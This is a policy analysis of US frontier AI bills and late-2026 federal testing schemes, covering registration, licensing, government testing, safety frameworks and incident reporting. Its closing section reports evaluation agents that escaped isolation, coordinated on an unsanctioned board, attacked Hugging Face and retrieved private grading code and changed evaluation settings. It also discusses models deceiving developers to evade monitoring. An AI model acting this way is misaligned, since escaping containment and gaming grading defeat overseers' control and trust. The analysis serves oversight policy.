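The FRONTIER Act would create a registration requirement worded like a licensing law. Under the bill text, linked from LegiScan, a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The rule would take effect a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Very large developers would also have to register, but those in the lowest tier would not.

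In this short statement, the company gives every name it does business under, the address of its headquarters and US offices, and three contacts, the first of whom answers the government's inquiries. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company need only name an owner with 50 per cent or more, probably because securities law already requires large shareholders of listed companies to identify themselves.

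The company would have to renew the statement every year, and sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or the information changes materially. The fees would cover only the cost of running the system. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls a "public registry".

The statement includes nothing about what a model can do. The Under Secretary may prescribe its form, and could presumably send back an incomplete one, but has no power to reject a company because its model is dangerous or its safeguards are poor. Any company that gives true answers and pays the fee is entitled to operate. Under a licensing law, an official could refuse the same company permission if it failed to show that its model or procedures were good enough.

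The penalty also suits a paperwork offence. A company that operates without a current statement, files false information or pays late owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year. Every covered company has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, so the fine alone is unlikely to make one register. But the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance.

Registration would still let the government know which companies were building frontier models, who owned them and whom to call in an emergency. Anderljung and colleagues counted registration among the basic requirements of frontier AI regulation because regulators cannot supervise developers they do not know about. The FRONTIER Act leaves the judgement about safety to its other provisions, including private verifiers licensed by the government and emergency orders against particular models.

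### The case against licences, and the replies

Critics of licensing worried that it would protect the companies asking for it. In the week of the 2023 hearing, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity published *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, which described Altman's proposal as a "regulatory moat". A large company can afford lawyers and months of testing that a new competitor may not. The group also expected compliance costs to help China catch up. Some supporters of licensing shared the concern about competition. Marcus told the senators that rules could "keep out the little players", and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation can increase the power of established companies.

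Altman replied that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. A high compute threshold largely achieves this. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies for smaller organisations. These measures protect small companies better than they protect a serious challenger, which would face the full cost of licensing just as it began to compete with the leaders. The sponsors of the December 2024 bill declared that new rules should not bar new entrants, but the bill had no subsidy or exemption for small developers, and its definition of a developer included companies that only fine-tuned a covered model.

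The industry's support for licensing did not last. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described him and three other technology executives as urging a hands-off approach. This weakens the claim that licensing was simply a way to protect OpenAI from competitors, since a company confident of that protection would have had reason to keep asking for it. The proposal also lost its best-known advocate in business.

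Open-weight models are harder to regulate because anyone with enough skill can retrain one to ignore its safety rules. A cautious regulator might therefore refuse every open release, which would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on free models. Altman told the 2023 hearing that he did not want to slow open-source work, but that even smaller models could cause great harm. The Romney framework's tiers were a reasonable answer, since a regulator could approve open release for low-risk models and keep riskier ones behind a company's own controls. The later bill expressly covered open-source releases but gave its office only the power to prohibit them, so it would have served open developers worse than the framework it came from.

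A licence also needs a test that an applicant can pass or fail, and in 2023 nobody had agreed on one. The newsletter Understanding AI wrote in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* that Altman's plan "isn't ready for prime time". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was more sympathetic to licensing but noted that the government would first have to define safety, responsibility and harm. Smith, who favoured considering licences, said that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy and that leading developers still discovered new abilities in their models after release.

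Smith drew the opposite conclusion from the critics and argued that, because a single test before release could miss so much, a licence should require repeated testing during training and monitoring afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to invest in standards first, partly because rules written too early might lock in poor methods. Both positions are sensible, but Smith's would let a government start licensing with imperfect tests and improve them, while the other would delay strict rules until better tests existed.

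The 2024 bill partly defined a test. Its office would first estimate a "baseline risk", meaning how capable a person would be of creating one of the listed threats without a covered frontier model. The evaluation would then measure how much the model added. Researchers can test this experimentally, for instance by giving the same task to people with and without the model. But the bill did not specify how large an increase would justify a prohibition. The baseline would also rise as models below the compute threshold improved, because those models would not be covered and so would count towards it. A frontier model might then appear to add little risk even as the total danger grew.

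Licences could also face a First Amendment challenge. American courts have treated computer code as speech, and they distrust rules that require official permission before publication. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that export licences for encryption source code violated the Constitution, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A developer wanting to publish model weights could make a similar argument. The government would answer that it was regulating what a model can do and that any effect on expression was incidental. It would have some support from *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another appeals court upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs.

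If a court regarded weights as protected speech, the procedure for refusing a licence would matter a lot. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, requires a quick decision, prompt court review and a burden of proof on the censor. The December 2024 bill had a 90-day limit, but its appeal process ended with the Commerce Secretary. A company could probably have sued under general administrative law, but with no guarantee of a fast ruling.

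Administrative law also limits how much Congress can leave to a regulator. Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle to follow, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A law that licensed "sophisticated" models without defining them would likely lead to years of litigation. Congress could put more detail in the statute, as the 2024 bill did with its list of risks and deadlines, but detailed statutory rules are slow to update as the technology changes, and Smith thought speed might be a regulator's most important attribute.

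## Federal testing before release

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, S. 2938, proposed compulsory government testing instead of licences. The Energy Department would test a model and report its findings but, unlike a licensing agency, would have no power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### What S. 2938 would require

The text published by the U.S. Congress would give the Energy Secretary 90 days from enactment to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every developer of a covered model would have to participate and, on request, supply the materials needed to run the program. These could include the model's code, training data and weights, and details of its architecture and training. The list also includes an "interface engine", probably a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model.

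Companies guard most of this material closely. With the weights and the right software, the department could run a model on its own computers, where the developer could not watch the tests. Its staff could also retrain the model to remove its safety rules and see what it can do without them, as someone who stole the weights might.

The programme would offer "standardized and classified" testing to estimate how likely each model is to cause one of the incidents listed in the bill, such as loss of control or weaponization. Testing would include jailbreaking, which means finding prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. The department's methods would have to match or exceed the techniques it expects attackers to use, and its red teams (testers who play the attacker) would need expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". This standard is demanding because such actors would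 include foreign governments' hackers.

The department would also, "to the extent feasible", arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind model evaluations". The bill does not define the second term. It probably means the testers would not know which company built the model, so that the developer's reputation could not influence them.

Each participant would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures the testers had identified. The department would also use the results to develop recommended containment protocols, contingency plans and other ways to reduce the risks. The bill does not require developers to follow any of these recommendations.

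Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, the plan would be based on only 270 days of testing. The plan would summarise what the tests showed about abilities such as self-replication and automated AI development. It would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. It would also advise on whether oversight required more money, a new office or a new agency. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year until the programme ended. The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

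### Why testing is not approval

The bill bars developers from deploying a covered model unless they are "in compliance" with the duties to participate and to supply materials. It sets no score that a model must reach and does not require the Secretary to set one. A developer that joined the programme and answered the department's requests could therefore lawfully release a model that did badly on every test.

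Several press accounts described the bill as stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and that the fines would apply to tools operating without "government clearance". The bill contains neither safety criteria nor a clearance procedure. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that systems would be "sidelined" until the developer had shown that its product complied with the programme, but the bill imposes its duties on the developer and sets no standard for the product. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* was more accurate, reporting that developers would have to submit information and could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements.

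In a press release, Hawley said that the testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", which fits the bill's text. Blumenthal went a little further and promised that the research would give the public information. The bill does not require this. The testing is classified, the reports go to developers and the plan goes to Congress.

The sponsors had a reasonable case for leaving out a pass mark. Without an agreed test of safety, a badly chosen threshold could block harmless models or give dangerous ones official approval. Under the bill, the government would collect evidence first and Congress could write the standard later. But the government could spend years testing models, find one that helped people make weapons, and have no power under the bill to stop its release. A warning might still influence the company, which would risk lawsuits if it ignored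 a specific danger and somebody was hurt. That pressure would be weaker if the report were classified and a court could not easily use it.

### One model's path through the programme

Suppose Congress enacts the bill on 1 March 2027. The Energy Department has until 30 May to open the programme and until 24 February 2028 to send Congress its plan. In June 2027 a hypothetical company, Corvane, prepares to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

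Corvane is already a covered developer because the bill's definition includes a company taking steps to start a training run. It must therefore participate before it has a model to test. The bill does not specify how a company joins or what participation involves at this stage.

Training ends in September, and the department asks for the weights, the code and a full copy of the training data. Corvane sends the weights and code but objects to copying the data, some of which it has licensed from publishers. The department may request only what is "necessary to carry out the program", but the bill has no procedure for settling disputes over what is necessary. Corvane could go to court, but it might be breaking the law by withholding the data in the meantime, in which case it could not release the model.

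Corvane gives in, and testing begins in October. The bill sets no limit on how long the tests may take, while the Senate's December 2024 bill gave its review office 90 days. In November, a rival releases a strong model and Corvane wants to respond immediately, but the testers have not finished.

Whether Corvane may release its model before the department finishes testing it depends on the meaning of "participate", which the bill does not define. Corvane would argue that it has joined the programme and handed over everything the department asked for, and that nothing in the bill requires it to wait for a report. The department could reply that a company which releases its model halfway through an evaluation has stopped participating. The wording favours Corvane, particularly since the programme only has to "offer" testing, but the department's reading better fits the bill's purpose of testing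 models before release. If a court accepted that reading, slow testing could delay a release indefinitely, giving the department something close to a veto that Congress never expressly granted.

Suppose Corvane waits, and the report it receives in January 2028 describes a jailbreak that produced useful instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The department recommends stronger filters and access only for vetted customers, but Corvane can publish the weights unchanged the same day. Thousands of people may have downloaded the model by February, when the department can describe the finding in its plan.

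During testing, Corvane's own engineers can use the model freely, because "deploy" covers only giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. After release, Corvane might add new abilities every few weeks, and the bill does not specify which updates would need more testing.

Read strictly, the bill could make it unlawful to keep offering existing frontier models for up to 90 days after enactment. The duty to participate has no starting date, so it would apply from the day of enactment, but there might be no programme to join for up to 90 days. "Deploy" includes selling or otherwise providing access, which a company does every day with a chatbot. Courts would be unlikely to accept that result, but a short transition clause would remove the doubt.

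### The case for the Energy Department

A tester checking whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon has to know which of its answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is secret. The Energy Department's national laboratories have staff with the necessary clearances, buildings where they can discuss secret material, and computers large enough to run a frontier model. A private testing firm would have trouble assembling all three. In a September 2026 post quoted by Rozen, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called for scientists at the laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could aid the development of biological or nuclear weapons or enable sophisticated cyberattacks.

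S. 2938 would also have the department study damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets, on which weapons scientists have no special expertise. Even on loss of control, others may have more of the relevant skills. A Democratic committee aide said in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that biological and nuclear tests might need national security expertise, while outside testers might know more about agents that deceive their operators or escape a test environment.

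S. 2938 authorises no money for the programme and gives the department no special hiring powers. The national laboratories already employ AI researchers, but testing every frontier model would take them away from other work. The December 2024 bill would have given its office money and hiring powers for a smaller task, mainly reviewing tests that developers ran themselves.

Security may be the most serious objection. An intruder in the department's systems could find weights and training data from all the AI companies rather than just one, along with reports on how to defeat their models' safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary White House scheme could attract attackers by concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems. S. 2938 would allow much broader collection, yet it has no section on storing,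 protecting or deleting what the department receives. The department would presumably apply its own rules for guarding secrets. It could also ask to test some models on the developer's computers, since the bill allows it to request weights but doesn't require it to.

The programme would also overlap with the Commerce Department's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems and helps write standards for them.

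### CAISI in the Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Trahan built their June 2026 discussion draft around CAISI, which the draft would write into law. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they took this part from S. 3952, a bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The statute would stop a future Commerce Secretary from abolishing the centre, but the section would expire after three years.

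The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives gives CAISI's director 27 duties, including evaluating American and foreign AI systems, developing testing methods, monitoring competitors' progress and writing voluntary standards for protecting models from theft and tampering. CAISI would also license the private organisations that audit developers. But this section of the draft does not require developers to submit models for government testing, and the centre's assessments would rely on public information, audit reports and whatever companies chose to provide.

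The draft would also bar CAISI from publishing information that a company shared under these provisions unless the company agreed, and would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using that information to regulate the activity it concerned. This would encourage companies to be candid, but if a developer volunteered a model and CAISI found that it could help build a weapon, officials could not rely on the developer's information to restrict the model. Hawley and Blumenthal, by contrast, wanted test data to give Congress a basis for regulation.

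The draft is much more practical than S. 2938 about funding and staffing. It authorises $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI's testing, standards and audit work, lets the centre charge large developers and auditors fees, and allows the Commerce Secretary to pay technical experts above the usual government scale.

The draft would also require CAISI to consult the Energy Secretary, along with defence, homeland security and intelligence officials, when designing its evaluation methods. A second consultation rule, meant for the evaluations themselves, cites the wrong paragraph and so applies to the centre's work on international standards. According to the summary from Representative Trahan's office, the Energy Department and NIST would jointly use the national laboratories to run testbeds, which are shared facilities for trying out AI systems. The Commerce Secretary would have to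 prevent the testbeds from duplicating existing Energy Department or private work.

Dividing the work this way looks better than giving it all to one department. CAISI could keep a single set of methods and be the developers' usual contact, while the laboratories could run the tests that need classified knowledge. S. 2938 makes participation compulsory, which the draft does not, and a bill could combine the two.

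CAISI's independence is in doubt. By November 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Unnamed sources told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked officials there to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The June draft would do little about this. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the center's director without Senate confirmation. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, but that is also part of the White House.

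### The Senate dispute over who should test

The senators negotiating a catastrophic risk bill in September 2026 faced the same problem, which Stan described as a fight over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with "government experts" to verify and test their models, but did not publicly name an agency. Cantwell named the national laboratories. Cruz said he would like to see a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, a phrase that could include private assessors. These short public statements don't show how far apart the senators were in private.

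Roll Call reported that Cantwell was not part of those negotiations. On 7 October she published her own six-point outline, under which NIST would write the standards. Models subject to them would undergo "continuous" testing by the government and third parties, with closer review for systems that showed dangerous capabilities. Continuous testing would address a weakness of S. 2938, which does not require retesting when a model changes. The outline left penalties for later and did not say whether a failed test would block a release. It may matter more than most outlines because Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027 and Cantwell would be in line to chair the committee.

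Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, preferred to give the testing role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. In July he proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061). A company would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The bill covers models that perform well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board within NIST would develop ways to measure performance on these tasks. The bill sets no compute threshold.

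Warner's bill would let operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure use an NSA testbed to see how an unreleased model might affect their systems. They could then fix weaknesses before attackers had the model, which is a practical advantage over S. 2938. After testing, the NSA would issue "voluntary security guidance". The penalty clause is muddled because it bases a company's fine on the number of days its model is available without this guidance. If a company missed the 21-day deadline and the NSA was late in writing the guidance, the fine would keep growing.

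| Proposal | Who tests | Developer's duty | Time set for testing | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | The developer, with review by a Commerce Department office | Compulsory | Up to 90 days for a review | The office may prohibit release |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Energy Department | Compulsory | None | Report and recommendations |
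| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | CAISI | Voluntary | None | Limits on using shared information to regulate |
| S. 5061, July 2026 | NSA | Compulsory access | Access 21 days before release | Voluntary guidance |

Only the December 2024 bill gave the reviewing agency an express power to stop a release because of what the tests showed.

### Voluntary testing in late 2026

No federal law required developers to submit frontier models for testing as of 6 December 2026, but some testing took place by agreement. The Congressional Research Service described earlier agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not include other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests.

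President Trump added a second arrangement on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires several agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies that would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

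The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. It covers only cyber capabilities, so its benchmarks would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service pointed to other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might not be enough to find the risks.

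Outsiders have had little chance to judge how well the scheme works. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Some secrecy is justified, because a company could train its model to do well on a published test and an attacker could learn from the questions. But the government could describe its procedure and list the kinds of risk it tests for without revealing the questions.

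In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors and that government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI companies. The Federation considered the extra time and resources manageable. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are also federally funded research centres, so S. 2938 could provide a similar separation if the laboratories ran the tests and officials in Washington handled the policy.

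In late September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a separate White House accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies would choose the auditors themselves, and the commitments set no deadline for the audits.

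## Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would rely on documents that developers write themselves: a safety framework describing how the company manages catastrophic risk, a public report on each new model, and confidential reports to the government. It would not create a federal testing programme. Leading AI companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws on frameworks and incident reporting that California, New York and Illinois have since passed.

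| Document | Who owes it | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large and very large developers | One year after enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, whichever is later | The public |
| Model report | Every frontier developer | At or before release | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large and very large developers | Every three months | Commerce Department |
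| Incident report | Every frontier developer | 72 hours | Commerce Department |
| Notice of imminent danger to life | Every frontier developer | 24 hours | Law enforcement |

### What a safety framework must cover

The bill text linked from LegiScan would require each large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that applies to all its frontier models. The framework must explain how the company:

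- incorporates widely accepted standards and best practices;
- sets the risk thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- assesses each model against those thresholds;
- uses the results to decide whether to release the model and whether to use it internally;
- has a third party assess the chance of a model exceeding the thresholds, and how well the company's safeguards work;
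- reviews and updates the framework, and decides when a modified model needs a new public report;
- protects unpublished model weights from tampering and theft;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure, through internal governance, that its staff follow the framework.

A risk threshold is the point at which a company treats a model's abilities as dangerous. For biology, a company might set the threshold at the ability to guide someone with an undergraduate degree through making a known virus. The company would then test each new model against it.

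The duty to comply gives these documents legal force. Suppose Corvane, the invented developer from the previous section, promises in its framework not to release any model that reaches its biology threshold, then releases one anyway. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have broken federal law and could owe a fine. If the framework were voluntary, Corvane would mainly risk its reputation.

But nothing on the list requires a company to hold a model back at any level of danger, so Corvane decides what to promise. A competitor could set its threshold much higher, or write that senior executives will decide case by case whether to release a model that has crossed it. Either framework would still cover every topic on the list, and the competitor could lawfully release a model that Corvane's framework would block.

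A company can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a "material modification" to publish a justification. Corvane could loosen its biology threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its justification weeks later. Companies need some freedom to revise their frameworks, because a threshold that once looked sensible may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Requiring the justification before the change takes effect would preserve that freedom and still give outsiders some warning.

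### The federal minimum requirements

Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for self-written frameworks, and would have to review those regulations at least once a year. The regulations would have to address every item on the list.

How much this adds depends on the regulations the Under Secretary writes. A modest regulation might require every framework to include a threshold for biological weapons and describe the tests behind it. A stricter one might set the highest threshold a company may choose, or the safeguards it must have before releasing a model that crosses the threshold. The bill clearly allows the modest regulation and probably allows the stricter one. But a company could challenge the stricter one in court by arguing that Congress authorised minimum requirements for the document,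 not for the model it describes. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide that question without deferring to the Under Secretary's interpretation.

A drafting gap makes the regulations weaker than the sponsors seem to have intended. The summary from Representative Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to" the federal minimum, but the section of the bill that requires frameworks never mentions the regulations, and its fines apply only to violations of that section. A court might well treat the minimum requirements as binding anyway, but a company facing a fine of up to $1 million a day would have reason to contest that reading. Adding one sentence to the bill would settle whether the requirements are binding.

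The June discussion draft published by the U.S. House of Representatives would have allowed, but not required, the Commerce Secretary to write rules on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for managing catastrophic risk. Both this power and the framework duty would have expired after three years. The July bill requires regulations and removes the expiry date, but no longer expressly mentions setting thresholds by rule.

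The Under Secretary would have only about six months to propose the rules, take public comments and publish final versions, while also setting up a new office. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute, which was preparing comments for the bill's sponsors, notes that the bill appropriates no money for this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill never mentions CAISI, which had most of these responsibilities in the June draft. Its author expected little from CAISI after recent departures but doubted that a new office would do better. If the rules came late, companies would still have to publish their frameworks at the one-year mark, with no federal minimum to meet.

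### The report on each model

The second document the bill requires is a transparency report. A developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions. It must also describe each assessment of catastrophic risk the developer carried out under its framework, the results, how far any third party was involved, and any other steps the developer took under the framework.

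Small developers must also publish this report, but they do not need a framework. Since the report has to cover only assessments made "pursuant to" a framework, a small developer's report could contain no safety information. For example, the hypothetical research lab in the coverage section, which has spent $14 billion but has no revenue, could release a very powerful model with only a page about the model's languages and intended uses. Requiring every frontier developer to report whatever risk assessments it has made would close this gap without making a university spin-off write a full framework.

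A company can meet the deadline by publishing the report when it releases the model. Users could then read about the model's risks before relying on it, but nobody outside the company would have time to object before the release. Senator Warner's bill, by comparison, would give the NSA access at least 21 days before release.

When a company must file a new report is also open to dispute. A "substantial modification" concerns how a company deploys a model, so Corvane could retrain a model to make it much better at chemistry, offer it through the same chatbot and say that the deployment had not changed. The Commerce Department could answer that the retrained version was a new model. The Under Secretary's criteria for substantial modifications could help resolve the dispute, but they could not easily extend the definition to cover training.

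A company that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may delay the public report until a wider release, provided it sends the report to the Under Secretary in the meantime. This would suit a company that gives power-grid operators early access to a model so they can find and repair weaknesses.

Developers may not knowingly make inaccurate statements or convey a false impression in a model report. The ban applies to every subject the report must cover, while the June draft's version applied only to catastrophic risk, its management and compliance with the framework. The ban does not apply to the framework itself or to incident reports, but other federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a government agency. The bill also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which is odd because people rarely make knowingly false statements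 in good faith.

### What companies may black out

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or its "risk-prevention mechanisms", or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction and keep the redacted information for at least five years. It must also send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

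The June draft did not require that copy, so a company could have withheld information from both the public and the government. The July bill requires it, but also lets companies withhold information from the public to protect their risk-prevention mechanisms. There is a sound case for this, because someone who knows exactly how a filter detects questions about nerve agents can evade it more easily. But outside researchers would most want to read about those mechanisms, and a developer could publish the headings of its safety plan and black out most of the text beneath them.

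The Under Secretary may set standards for justifying redactions but has no duty to check the redactions. The bill requires the office to review every incident report from a developer but does not require it to review the unredacted copies.

### Risks from internal use

Developers would not have to submit a model report until they release a model, so the reports would come too late to address a company's own use before release, and unreleased models would not have one. Large developers would therefore have to send the Under Secretary a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless the Under Secretary accepts another "reasonable schedule" proposed by the company.

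The June draft would have had the government set up a voluntary channel for such reports, but it would have required each framework to explain how the company managed risks from internal use, including the risk that a model would get around its oversight. The July bill removed that requirement. Its frameworks must still explain how a company decides whether to use a model internally, but the company makes that decision at the start, and the danger may appear weeks later. Congress could easily require both the quarterly summary and the explanation of how companies manage internal-use risks.

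The summaries would be confidential. The bill sets few requirements for their contents, so one company might send 40 pages with test results and another a paragraph concluding that the risk was low.

### Reporting a critical safety incident

The bill defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or someone modifying or stealing them;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
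3. loss of control of a frontier model;
4. a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm. The June draft had three kinds: weight theft or tampering, loss of control, and "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, the third would have included every successful jailbreak. Because users jailbreak chatbots constantly, the Commerce Department could have received thousands of trivial reports.

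The July bill avoids that flood of reports but probably leaves out some serious events. Suppose a user gets past a model's filters and obtains accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and the developer notices before anyone uses them. The developer would probably not have to report this, because nobody has stolen the weights or suffered harm, and the model has neither escaped the developer's control nor deceived anyone. The June draft would have required a report.

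A developer must report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that the incident has occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided in" the paragraph containing the 24-hour rule, so a developer could conclude that a call to the police replaces the report to the Commerce Department. The department would then receive reports of the less urgent incidents but not of the worst ones. The sponsors presumably wanted both reports.

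A report need only include the date, the reason the event counts as a critical safety incident, whether it involved internal use, and anything the Under Secretary adds by regulation. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the lack of any power to investigate. The office could not demand documents or compel anyone to answer questions about an incident. The paper compares this with aviation, where one system collects confidential reports and the National Transportation Safety Board, which has subpoena power, investigates crashes. It also cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel modelled on the aviation board. The panel produced a useful study of an intrusion into Microsoft's systems, but it was not established by statute, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 during another investigation.

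Members of the public, including a developer's own employees, could also send confidential reports. The Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers and could review the others. The June draft would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July bill has no such provision, so an engineer who reported an incident her employer had hidden could lose her job.

### The Hugging Face break-in under the bill's definitions

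In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

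Rep. Trahan's office released a statement with the FRONTIER Act that called that week's escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Whether OpenAI would have had to report it depends on how one reads the four definitions. No court or agency has interpreted the text, so the analysis below is only one reading of it. It assumes that the agents' model was above the compute threshold.

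**Weights.** These accounts mention settings and grading code but not the theft of OpenAI's weights, so the first definition does not clearly apply. Hugging Face stores other companies' models, and the agents that broke in might have reached private weights. But a developer must report incidents involving "a frontier model of such developer", so the duty to report would more obviously fall on the company whose weights the agents took. Hugging Face would not have to report unless it had trained a frontier model.

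**Catastrophic harm.** The bill lists an autonomous cyberattack as one way a model can cause a catastrophe, but nothing in these accounts suggests deaths, injuries or property damage on the required scale.

**Loss of control** is the best fit. The bill does not define the term, but agents that were supposed to stay isolated attacked another company's systems. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that any model that breaks out of its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing, has evaded its developer's control. OpenAI might reply that a company loses control only when it can no longer shut a model down. That reading would exclude almost everything short of disaster, and it would make little sense in a definition that lists harm separately. The Canary Institute still wanted the sponsors to state in the bill that breaking out of a sandbox counts as loss of control.

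The fourth definition, deception, is harder to apply. An agent that finds a hole in a network has evaded a control, but it has not necessarily deceived anybody. The case for deception would be much stronger if agents hid their messages or disguised their activity from OpenAI's monitors. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorised attack is evidence of such a risk, though OpenAI could cite the limited damage as evidence against it.

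The exclusion for evaluations covers those "designed to elicit such behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. OpenAI's agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation, which normally measures how well a model can hack. The exclusion should not apply unless OpenAI designed the evaluation to test whether the agents would deceive their overseers. If it did, the company could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test. The Commerce Department could answer that the test ended when the agents reached a real company's computers.

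The loss-of-control definition doesn't exclude evaluations, and it doesn't really need to. In a well-designed escape test, the developer puts a false barrier inside a real one. An agent that gets past the false barrier is still contained, so the developer has not lost control of it, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face got past the real barrier.

On this reading, OpenAI would probably have had to file a report within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that OpenAI published its account five days after Hugging Face published its own. If OpenAI had learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face's account, its federal report would have been due about two days before its public account came out.

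The public would not have seen that report, because incident reports are confidential. The bill guarantees publication only of anonymised, combined information, in an annual report to Congress and the president starting by 1 January 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials might have to keep the description vague to avoid identifying the company. Under the Act, the government would have learned about the break-in sooner, but the Act would have done less to make it public than the statement from Trahan's office suggests.

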